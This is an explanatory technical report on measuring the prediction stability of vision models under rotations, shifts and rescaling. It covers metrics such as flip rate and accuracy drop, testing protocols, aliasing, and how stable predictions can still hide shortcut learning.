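# Prediction stability as a measure of geometric robustness in vision models, and how it can hide shortcut learning

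## What prediction stability is and what it is used to show

Prediction stability is the degree to which a model's output stays the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter. This report covers geometric changes to images, namely rotating, shifting, and resizing them. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a quarter-turn, so a good classifier should still label it "cow". To measure stability, a tester runs the model on the original images and on transformed copies, then compares the predictions.

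People run this test for different reasons. Aerial photographs have no natural top, so a system that analyses them needs to recognise a ship whichever way it points. People also use the test to check network designs that are meant to keep rotations or shifts from affecting predictions. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) points out that such guarantees often weaken in practice, partly because a digital image is a finite grid of pixels. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) suggests using stability to choose between models when the test images have no labels.

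Prediction stability is also taken as evidence of something stronger. When a developer reports that a model's predictions stay the same under rotation and calls the model robust, the reader takes this to mean that the model recognises the object itself. Whether stability supports that conclusion depends on what the tester measured and what the model was responding to.

### From an image to a prediction

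An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process an image in a series of layers and learn their settings from labelled examples. The image enters as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The activations before the final prediction make up the model's internal representation of the image. The last layer produces one raw score per class.

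Suppose there are three classes, and the raw scores for one photograph are 3 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for camel. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total so that the results add up to one. The probabilities are roughly 0.84 for cow, 0.11 for horse and 0.04 for camel. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cow, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.84.

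Confidence describes the model's output and does not guarantee that the answer is right. A model is well calibrated at a confidence of 0.84 if it is right in about 84 of every 100 cases with that confidence, but a tester has to check this separately. Softmax also produces probabilities that add up to one for a picture of a teapot, even if the only classes are cow, horse and camel.

If a quarter-turn of the photograph changes the raw scores to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the model still predicts cow, but its confidence drops to 0.51. Measures of stability differ in how they treat a change in the probabilities that leaves the predicted class the same. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of image pairs on which the predicted class changes after the transformation. It counts this pair as stable.

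### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

A model is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input does not change the output. An image classifier should usually be invariant to rotation. For example, it should label a photograph of a cow "cow" whichever way up the photograph is.

Other outputs should change when the image is transformed. An object detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where an object lies in the image. If a cow stands in the top right corner, rotating the image a quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the cow to the top left, and the box should move with it. A detector that left its box in the top right would be invariant, but its prediction would be wrong. The detector should instead be equivariant, meaning that its output changes to match the transformation of the input. Rotating the image and then running the detector should give the same box as running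 the detector and then rotating the box.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the output stays the same when the input is transformed. A single system may need both properties. If a cow moves within an image, a detector should still label it "cow", but the box around it should move too.

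Researchers use the mathematical idea of a group to specify which transformations a claim of invariance covers. A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, if applying any two members in succession gives the same result as a single member, and if every member can be undone by a member of the set. For example, rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C4. A turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 180 equals a turn of 270, and a turn of 270 undoes a turn of 90 by bringing the image back to its starting position.

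The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the transformations produce. Under C4, the orbit of a cow photograph has four members: upright, on one side, upside down and on the other side. Starting from the upside-down version gives the same four pictures, so nothing in the orbit marks one as the original. A classifier that is invariant to C4 gives the same output on all four.

Many sets of transformations that testers use are not groups in the strict sense. For example, tilts of up to 15 degrees are not a group, because two tilts of 10 degrees make one of 20, which is outside the set. The word "orbit" can still be used for such a set, where it means every version of the image that the set produces.

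Invariance is desirable only when the transformation leaves the right answer unchanged. Measuring stability can't establish this, so the tester has to know it beforehand. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, for example, and a digit classifier that gave both the same label would be making a mistake.

### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

The terms so far describe how outputs behave. A further set describes what in the image produces them.

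A core feature is a property that makes the image an instance of its class, such as the shape of the object. The term comes from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which uses it for visual features that are "always a part of the object definition". The paper contrasts these with spurious features, which tend to appear alongside the object without being part of it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

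A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between an incidental feature and the class label. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) names backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical sources, and calls these links spurious because they tend to change when the data come from somewhere else. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) stresses that a feature may match the label perfectly throughout a dataset and still have nothing to do with the task.

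The same survey traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries one photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The survey also notes that a feature's relevance depends on the task. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction.

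A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that relies on a spurious correlation in the data, so it works on the usual data and fails when that correlation breaks. The standard account is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). In one of its examples, a classifier seems to recognise cows very well but gets them wrong when they are away from grassland, for instance on a beach. These errors reveal that the classifier had been using grass as a sign of "cow".

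Most of the training pictures show cows on pasture, so at least two rules fit them: one based on the shape and parts of a cow, and one based on grass. The pictures and labels don't determine which rule the model should use, and it may learn the grass rule if that is easier. The developer then tests the model on pictures held back from the same collection. Cows stand on grass in those pictures too, so both rules pass and the developer may not notice the problem.

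Geirhos and colleagues describe such a test as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the test images come from the same source, and in the same way, as the training images. To tell the two rules apart, the developer needs out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches. A larger dataset may not solve the problem, because a bigger collection of ordinary cow photographs still mostly shows cows on grass.

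The line between core features and shortcuts is not always clear. Ye and colleagues list texture among the non-essential features. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as one of an object's real attributes, and fault models that identify the object by texture alone and ignore its shape. They also concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. Anyone who says a model uses a shortcut therefore has to say first what the model was supposed to use. This is easy for the cow, but may not be for a subtle sign of disease on an X-ray.

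### Three questions behind the word "robust"

When somebody describes a prediction as robust, they may be answering any of these questions:

- Is the prediction correct?
- Does it stay the same when the image changes?
- Which features does it rest on?

Official definitions of robustness and stability differ. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a definition in which a robust system maintains its "level of performance" when circumstances vary. For a classifier, performance usually means accuracy, the share of images it gets right, so a tester needs to know the right answers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in their draft standard DIS 24029-3, define stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A tester can check this by comparing outputs with each other, without knowing the right answers.

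A model can keep the same accuracy when images are rotated and still change some of its predictions. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 upright images correctly, and 90 of the same 100 after a quarter-turn. If the ten errors on the rotated images fall on different images from the ten errors on the upright ones, the model has changed its answer on 20 images, a flip rate of 20 per cent. A model can also be perfectly stable and wrong, for example by calling the same horse a cow in all four orientations.

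Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) accounted for this second possibility in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, which describes a training method for models that answer questions about images. The method gives a model a bonus for giving the same answer to an image and to its rotated copy. Because a model can be consistently wrong, it receives the bonus only if that answer is correct.

Both senses of robustness are in current use. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) says that most evaluations rely on task performance, such as accuracy, and proposes a measure that needs no labels. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) adds that a robustness test examines only whether a single trained model's outputs change. Two classifiers can therefore each be completely stable under rotation and still disagree about every photograph.

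*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) treats robustness as a relation between a target, which should remain stable, and a modifier, which somebody changes. A complete claim also states a domain, which is the range of changes considered, and a tolerance, which is how much the target may acceptably move. "Our model is robust to rotation" specifies only the modifier. A complete version would be "The predicted class changes on no more than 2 per cent of images under quarter-turns", where the target is the predicted class, the modifier is the orientation of the image, the domain is the set of quarter-turns, and the tolerance is 2 per cent. If the target were accuracy instead, the developer would need a different test.

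A classifier that relies on grass can be accurate and give stable predictions across transformed copies of an image, since a pasture is still green upside down. Finding out which features it uses therefore requires changing the suspected feature and observing the output, or examining the model's internal representation. Freiesleben and Grote mention a medical example of the first approach, in which investigators manipulated the diagnostic markers fed to a model for predicting kidney failure to see whether its output tracked clinically meaningful information.

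### Four scores for prediction stability

Lin and colleagues group four scores under the term "prediction stability". All four are output-level metrics, meaning they use only the model's predictions and not its internal activations. Lin and colleagues argue that the scores therefore cannot show whether stability comes from a sound representation or from a shortcut.

Accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the transformed images. Relative corruption error sums the rise in a model's error over several severities of a distortion, then divides by the same sum for a baseline model. Both measures require labels and don't use confidence. Deng and colleagues introduced effective invariance (EI), which requires no labels. It scores an image pair zero if the predicted class changes and otherwise gives it the geometric mean of the two confidences, and these scores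 are then averaged over all images. Kvinge and colleagues introduced softmax G-EED (G-empirical equivariance deviation, where G is the group of transformations), which also requires no labels. It averages the KL divergence between each prediction in an orbit and the orbit's mean prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so softmax G-EED uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the confidence.

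A high EI indicates stability, whereas a high value on any of the other three scores indicates a problem. Which scores a tester can use often depends on whether labels are available. With a trained model and ten thousand unlabelled aerial photographs, for example, a team can compute EI and softmax G-EED immediately, but someone must label the photographs before the team can compute accuracy drop.

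## Choosing and applying the geometric transformations

The result of a stability test depends on how the tester transforms the images and summarizes the measurements. Two teams can test the same model under rotation and get very different numbers because one rotated the images by 10 degrees and the other by 90, or because one reported the average and the other the worst case.

### Keeping the right answer the same

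The tester first has to check that the transformation leaves the label unchanged. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, and it can change longer text too. The characters appear upside down and in reverse order, which may produce a different readable string. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses such strings to test whether models can predict the new reading. In a stability test on the same pictures, a model that read every string correctly would look unstable because its answers would change with the rotation.

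Whether a transformation preserves the correct answer also depends on the task. A quarter-turn doesn't change the answer to "Which animal is this?", but it may change the answer to "Is the cow to the left of the tree?" *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, therefore treats spatial questions as a partial exception to its assumption that mild shifts and rotations preserve the answer.

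A shift can also push the object out of the picture. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They used only photographs in which the labelled object stayed inside the frame after every shift. Without this check, a tester may count a sensible change of prediction as a failure.

### Choosing a realistic range

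The range of each transformation should match the changes that will occur in the model's inputs during use. For aerial photographs, that means rotations through the full 360 degrees. With a camera bolted above a conveyor belt, the image may shift by only a few pixels.

Published ranges vary widely. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10 per cent of the image size, so the copies still looked much like the originals. Shifman and Weiss used shifts of one to nine pixels, which imitate a slight turn of the camera. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) object that developers who add rotated images to their training data often choose the range artificially, without knowing which rotations will occur.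 The same objection applies to the ranges used in testing.

Results for a wide range of transformations also need to be broken down by the size of the change. A model that never fails on rotations below 20 degrees but often fails on larger ones can have the same average failure rate as a model that fails moderately often at every angle, but only the first is safe for a camera that tilts slightly.

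### Filling borders and interpolating pixels

Rotating a square image by 45 degrees within a frame of the same size cuts off its corners and leaves about 17 per cent of the frame empty. Shifting an image leaves an empty strip. Testers have several methods for dealing with these gaps, but each changes the image in some other way.

| Method | What happens at the edge | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | Black pixels fill the gap | Adds a border that few training photographs have |
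| Black canvas | The tester adds a black margin first, so no content leaves the frame | Every image, including the original, has a black surround |
| Reflection | A mirror image of the nearby content fills the gap | Can duplicate part of an object |
| Cyclic shift | Pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other | Creates a visible seam in most photographs |
| Crop shift | The tester moves a window across a larger image | Some content leaves and new content enters |

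Engstrom and colleagues tested whether lost image content explained the errors they saw. With black fill, a standard ImageNet classifier got 31 per cent of images right under the worst rotation and shift they could find. When they placed the images on a black canvas, which kept all the content, a classifier trained on such images got only 15 per cent right. Lost content was therefore not the main cause of the errors, although the two classifiers were trained on different images.

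Crop shifts are closest to what a moving camera does, whereas cyclic shifts are easier to analyse mathematically. Stability under one does not guarantee stability under the other. Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose design guarantees stable output under cyclic shifts, and found that the worst one-pixel crop shift still changed the predicted class on 2.7 per cent of images.

Blur from interpolation may also change a prediction. After most rotations, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software has to estimate their values. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 100, 0, a half-pixel shift turns the single bright pixel into two pixels of 50. The copy is therefore blurred as well as moved. One check is to rotate the image and then rotate it back. If the prediction also changes on this upright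 but blurred copy, the rotation is not the only cause.

These details can change which model looks best. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compared several vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into patches and process the relations between them. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but it did better than several designs that combine transformers with older techniques under fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation.

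Quarter-turns avoid both problems because, on a square image, every pixel lands exactly on another pixel's position and the frame stays full. For this reason, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) used only turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees on photographs and drawings of objects in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. For handwritten characters they also used smaller angles, because white filler is invisible against a white background. Quarter-turns reveal little about small tilts, though, since a model may be stable at all four orientations and still fail at 20 degrees.

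### Fixed changes, random samples and worst cases

The simplest test applies the same changes to every image. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026), for example, uses a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a quarter-turn and a half-turn. The benchmarks ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P also fix their distortions in advance. Other tests draw a random change for each image. If the draws resemble real conditions, this estimates how often the model will fail in use. A worst-case test searches the allowed range for any change that makes the model fail.

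Suppose a tester shifts each of 100 images by one pixel in eight directions. The predicted class changes on 20 of them, each under exactly one of the eight shifts. A random shift changes the class in 20 of 800 cases, or 2.5 per cent. The worst-case figure is 20 per cent, because an adversary could pick the harmful shift for each of those 20 images. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

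Engstrom and colleagues compared ways of choosing rotations and shifts for a standard ImageNet classifier:

| How they chose the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 76% |
| One random change | 63% |
| Gradient search | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 48% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 changes | 31% |

The grid combined five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. Gradient search starts from a random change and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the model's error. It works well for finding tiny pixel-by-pixel changes that fool a classifier, but here it did no better than a single randomly chosen change. The error rises and falls irregularly as the angle changes, so the search gets stuck. Relying on it would give a worst case of 63 per cent when the true figure was 31 per cent or lower.

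A grid can also miss harmful transformations that lie between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations and found only slightly lower accuracy than with a coarser one. A moderate grid seems to be enough for rotations and shifts, which three numbers can describe.

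In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) looked for the smallest geometric change that alters the predicted class. Their algorithm, ManiFool, applies a small geometric change that reduces the predicted class's lead over a rival class, and repeats until the prediction changes. They measured the total change as the distance the image's pixel values move along the way, which makes rotations, shifts and rescalings comparable. A larger average distance means a more robust model.

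They also measured how large a random change had to be to alter half of the predictions. The two measures broadly agreed but ranked the networks in slightly different orders, so a tester can't assume that the best model on average is also the best in the worst case.

ManiFool may miss the smallest transformation that changes the prediction. On handwritten digits under rotation and shift, it found an average distance of 1.40, while an exhaustive search found 1.33. The exhaustive search took 23.9 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 for ManiFool. Any error from an incomplete search makes the model look more robust than it is.

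### When the transformations form a group

Rotations by equal steps round the circle form a group. Singhal and colleagues use eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Adding mirror images to the four quarter-turns of C4 gives a group of eight transformations called D4. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) builds networks for D4, the six-fold group D6, and smaller groups within them, and tests the networks on aerial photographs. A network invariant to D4 is also invariant to C4, but stability under quarter-turns is no evidence of stability under mirroring.

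Transformations of stored images generally follow these rules only approximately. Eight turns of 45 degrees should return a picture to its starting position unchanged, but each turn cuts off corners and blurs detail. Quarter-turns of a square image and cyclic shifts by whole pixels follow the rules exactly.

Rescaling that loses detail does not form a group, because it can't be undone. For example, if software halves an image by averaging each block of four pixels, a block with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes 25, and so does a block of four 25s. Enlarging the image again can't recover the original block. Crop shifts also lose information at the edge. Singhal and colleagues note that their method, which turns each image to a typical view before classifying it, has a guarantee that holds only for transformations that can be undone. A change of viewpoint can't be undone, because it hides some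 surfaces of an object.

A test on such a set can still be useful, but the tester has to say which image counts as the original. The versions produced from a small, blurred image differ from those produced from the sharp one, so the orbit depends on the starting image.

### The one-pixel tests of Azulay and Weiss

An influential early study, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), shows how much these choices matter. It tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Many people assumed that this design, together with training on randomly cropped images, made the networks insensitive to small shifts.

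Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made pairs that differed by a single pixel, using four protocols:

1. **Crop:** choose a random square from the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, then move the square one pixel diagonally.
2. **Black border:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, then move it by one pixel.
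3. **Inpainting:** do the same, but fill the background with weighted averages of nearby image pixels.
4. **Rescaling:** keep the small photograph in place on black and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

All four transformations move or resize the whole photograph, so they do not test the effect of moving an object against its background. People could not see the difference between the two images in a pair.

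The study measured the flip rate, which is the probability that the top class changed, and the mean absolute change in the probability of the class that was on top in the first image. The second measure guards against a misleading flip rate, since a trivial change can swap the top two classes if their probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40.

In some protocols, the chance of a changed prediction approached 30 per cent. The flip rates for two of the protocols also varied with the software package that supplied the trained network:

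| Network | Package | Crop | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

For ResNet50 in PyTorch, the mean absolute change was 0.04 with cropping and 0.086 with black borders, so the prediction flips did not come only from near-ties between classes. These are average-case results because Azulay and Weiss did not search for a harmful shift.

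One objection to the black-border figure, which Azulay and Weiss raise themselves, is that the networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black. When the researchers enlarged the embedded photograph to about 220 pixels, close to the usual input size, the flip rate fell to around 10 per cent. Quoting "30 per cent" without describing the protocol therefore exaggerates how often these networks fail on ordinary photographs.

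### How subsampling causes aliasing

Subsampling is part of the explanation. To save computation, most convolutional networks keep only some of the values that a layer produces, such as every second one. If the values change too sharply from one position to the next, the remaining ones misrepresent the pattern, a distortion called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, avoiding aliasing requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal.

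A filter might respond to a cow's ear with a 1 at the ear's position and 0 elsewhere. The network later adds up these responses across the image, so the total should not depend on where the ear is. The table below, adapted from an example by Azulay and Weiss with smaller numbers, shows what happens when the ear moves by one position.

| Step | Before the shift | After the shift | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
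| Filter response | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep the first, third and fifth values | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Blur the response instead | 0 1 2 1 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep the same three positions | 0 2 0 | 0 1 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Set values below 2 to zero | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 and 0 |

Without blurring, the network detects the ear in one position and misses it in the other. Blurring beforehand spreads the response over several positions, so the totals match again. But networks contain nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero, and the last row shows that these can bring the difference back.

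Deep networks subsample repeatedly, which makes the problem worse. InceptionResNetV2, another network in the study, subsamples by a combined factor of 60, which leaves exact invariance only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 per cent of the predictions based on early layers, and a larger share of those based on deeper layers.

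Adding blur to the networks helped only partly, as about 15 per cent of predictions on small embedded photographs still changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, a network with no subsampling was perfectly stable under shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary network, but this design needs too much computation for large images.

### Full and partial invariance

Aliasing explains why the design does not guarantee invariance, but not why the networks failed to learn it from the shifted crops in their training data. To explain this failure, Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance. A fully invariant system, such as a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble its training images.

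Their evidence suggests partial invariance. ImageNet has a strong photographer's bias, because people tend to centre the subject and photograph it at a typical size. Nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. The flip rate was close to zero for the most similar photographs but approached 30 per cent for the least similar, even with the crop protocol.

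Training on more kinds of transformed image did not solve this. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it mainly improved stability on images made with the same protocol as the training images. A developer who trains and tests a model on tilts of up to 30 degrees, using pictures from the same collection, may therefore be measuring only partial invariance. To support a broader claim, the developer needs to test on images from the place where people will use the model.

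### Shifts and rotations in recent models

Newer models are more stable under small shifts, but few are perfectly stable. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. A random one-pixel crop shift changed its predicted class on 2.4 per cent of images, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it on 6.6 per cent. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the worst-case figure rose to about 16 per cent.

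The same study's better-known figure, roughly 40 per cent, measures how often the worst one-pixel shift changed which other picture the model treated as most similar. Shifman and Weiss used the model's internal representation to find this closest match among 1,300 other pictures of the same class. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) describes the figure as the share of predictions that changed, which overstates the instability of the class labels about sixfold.

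Michaeli and Soudry found that random cyclic shifts left the prediction of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, unchanged on 91.4 per cent of ImageNet images. But the model's accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to 70.9 per cent under the worst whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction. Their redesigned version, which suppresses aliasing throughout the network, kept the same prediction on 99.5 per cent of images and had a worst-case accuracy of 81.3 per cent, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

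Rotation changes predictions more often than mirroring does. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) reports that mirroring images from left to right changed the predicted class on 1.1 per cent of images for ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, while rotating them changed it on 4.7 per cent. Rotation changed the predicted class on 18.6 per cent of images for the much smaller ViT-Tiny.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could label each region of an image from DINOv2's activations. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. A cyclic shift of the image lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.760, but a 90-degree rotation lowered it to 0.456. The test rotated the activations back before scoring, so an equivariant model would have kept its score.

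Qiu and colleagues asked models that handle both images and text whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, recognised 99 per cent of rotated photographs but only 70 per cent of rotated handwritten characters from a range of scripts. These figures are not flip rates, because the task requires a model to compare two images, but they suggest that a rotation test on familiar photographs can overstate how well a model handles rotation in general.

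## Accuracy drop and relative corruption error

Accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the transformed ones, in percentage points. For the classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested, accuracy fell from 76 to 31 per cent in the worst case, a drop of 45 points. Some testers divide the drop by the original accuracy, which here gives a relative drop of 45/76, or 59 per cent.

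The two versions can point in opposite directions. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 133 distorted versions of two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mainly tests perception, while MMMU-Pro is a harder set that needs expert knowledge and reasoning. Under a strong elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, the model Qwen3-VL-30B had these results:

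| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 90.7% | 40.7% |
| Accuracy drop | 23.2 points | 13.9 points |
| Drop as a share of original accuracy | 26% | 34% |

The model lost more percentage points of accuracy on MMBench, but a larger share of its original accuracy on MMMU-Pro. A report should always include the original accuracy so that readers can convert between the two measures.

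Guessing also limits how far accuracy can fall. MMMU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that learns nothing from the image still answers about 10% correctly by chance. Qwen3-VL-30B's score of 41% on MMMU-Pro could therefore fall by only about 31 points, however badly the distortion damaged the images.

### Why a small drop can hide many changes

Saxena and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right a helpful flip. The accuracy drop is the share of harmful flips minus the share of helpful ones.

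Zou and colleagues published both counts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 754 pairs of original and rotated images from GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. After rotation, 78 answers became wrong and 57 became right. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points (21 answers), but correctness changed on 17.9 per cent of the questions (135).

They also tested two further-trained versions. One was trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. The other was trained with ConsistRoll, their own method, which gives a bonus for consistent, correct answers.

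| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78 | 57 | 2.8 points | 17.9% |
| With GRPO | 65 | 55 | 1.3 points | 15.9% |
| With ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | −1.1 points | 12.5% |

The ConsistRoll version was slightly more accurate on the rotated images than on the originals, but rotation changed its answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right on one question in eight. Someone who saw only the accuracy drop would miss these changes and conclude that rotation did no harm.

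Helpful flips can cancel more of the harmful ones when a model already makes many mistakes, because there are more wrong answers to correct. Saxena and colleagues' results for images mirrored from left to right show this. On MMBench, mirroring produced 9.0 per cent harmful flips and 1.9 per cent helpful ones, averaged over nine models. On MMMU-Pro the figures were 7.2 and 3.6 per cent, so helpful flips offset half of the harmful ones.

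### Flip rate

The flip rate avoids this cancellation because it counts every pair on which the predicted class changes, in either direction. It also counts changes from one wrong class to another, which leave accuracy untouched. Suppose a tester rotates 100 images and gets these results:

| Original image | Rotated image | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
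| Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 6 |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | 15 |

Accuracy falls 5 points, from 72 to 67 per cent. The prediction changes on 12 + 7 + 6 = 25 images, so the flip rate is 25 per cent.

The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy drop, because a model can only lose a correct answer by changing its prediction. A large accuracy drop therefore means that many predictions changed, but many can also change when the drop is small. The flip rate doesn't show whether the changes made the model better or worse, so a tester with labels should report both measures.

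Published "flip rates" often measure something else. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses the term for a ratio between two models. The table applies four definitions to the 100 rotated images, assuming for the last one that a baseline model changes its prediction on 50 of them.

| Definition | What it counts | Result |
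|---|---|---|
| Flip rate in the plain sense | Any change of predicted class | 25% |
| Zou and colleagues, total flips | Changes between right and wrong | 19% |
| Saxena and colleagues, answer-flip rate | Changes from right to wrong | 12% |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, Flip Rate | Any change, divided by the baseline's figure | 50% |

The 17.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a lower bound on the share of questions on which its answer changed, because it leaves out those on which the model switched from one wrong option to another.

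Lin and colleagues credit accuracy drop to Azulay and Weiss. But the opening experiments of Azulay and Weiss measure changes in the model's output without using the correct labels, so their flip rates are not losses of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues are a better source to cite because they had already compared accuracy before and after rotations and shifts in 2017.

### Testing whether a drop could be chance

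A drop of 2.8 points on 754 questions may be luck. Since each question appears twice, once with the original image and once with the rotated one, the right check is a paired test. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which correctness changed. If rotation did no harm on average, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the calculation is:

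(|78 − 57| − 1)² / (78 + 57) = 400 / 135 = 2.96

Comparing this value with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.085, meaning that 135 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 78 to 57 about 8.5 per cent of the time. This is above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so the result does not establish that rotation lowers this model's accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.2 to 5.8 points.

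Ignoring the pairing would make the test weaker. If accuracy were about 60 per cent, treating the originals and copies as two unrelated sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the paired calculation.

A high p-value from McNemar's test is not evidence of stability, however, because the test measures only the net effect. If 300 answers had become wrong and 300 had become right, the p-value would be 1, even though correctness changed on 80 per cent of the questions. A claim of stability has to rest on the number of changes, which fell from 135 in the original model to 94 in the ConsistRoll version. That fall has a p-value of about 0.003, even in a test that ignores the pairing. This compares two particular trained models, and another training run might produce a different gap.

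Two complications are common in practice:

- If the tester makes several rotated copies of each image, the resulting pairs are not independent, because an image that fails at 20 degrees is likely to fail at 25 as well. The tester should then resample whole images, each with all its copies, to estimate the uncertainty.
- Some models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Running the original images twice shows how many changes occur without any transformation.

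### Recent results for vision-language models

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) measured plain flip rates. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identifies two monarch butterflies in a picture, but its answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the image moves two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" swung widely as the shift varied, so the two answers were not nearly tied.

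For the main test, they cyclically shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels. They also rotated each image by 30 degrees in either direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. The questions came from NaturalBench, which pairs every question with two images that require different answers. The table shows the share of altered copies that changed the answer and the share of images for which at least one copy did.

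| Model | Shifts: copies | Shifts: images | Rotations: copies | Rotations: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |

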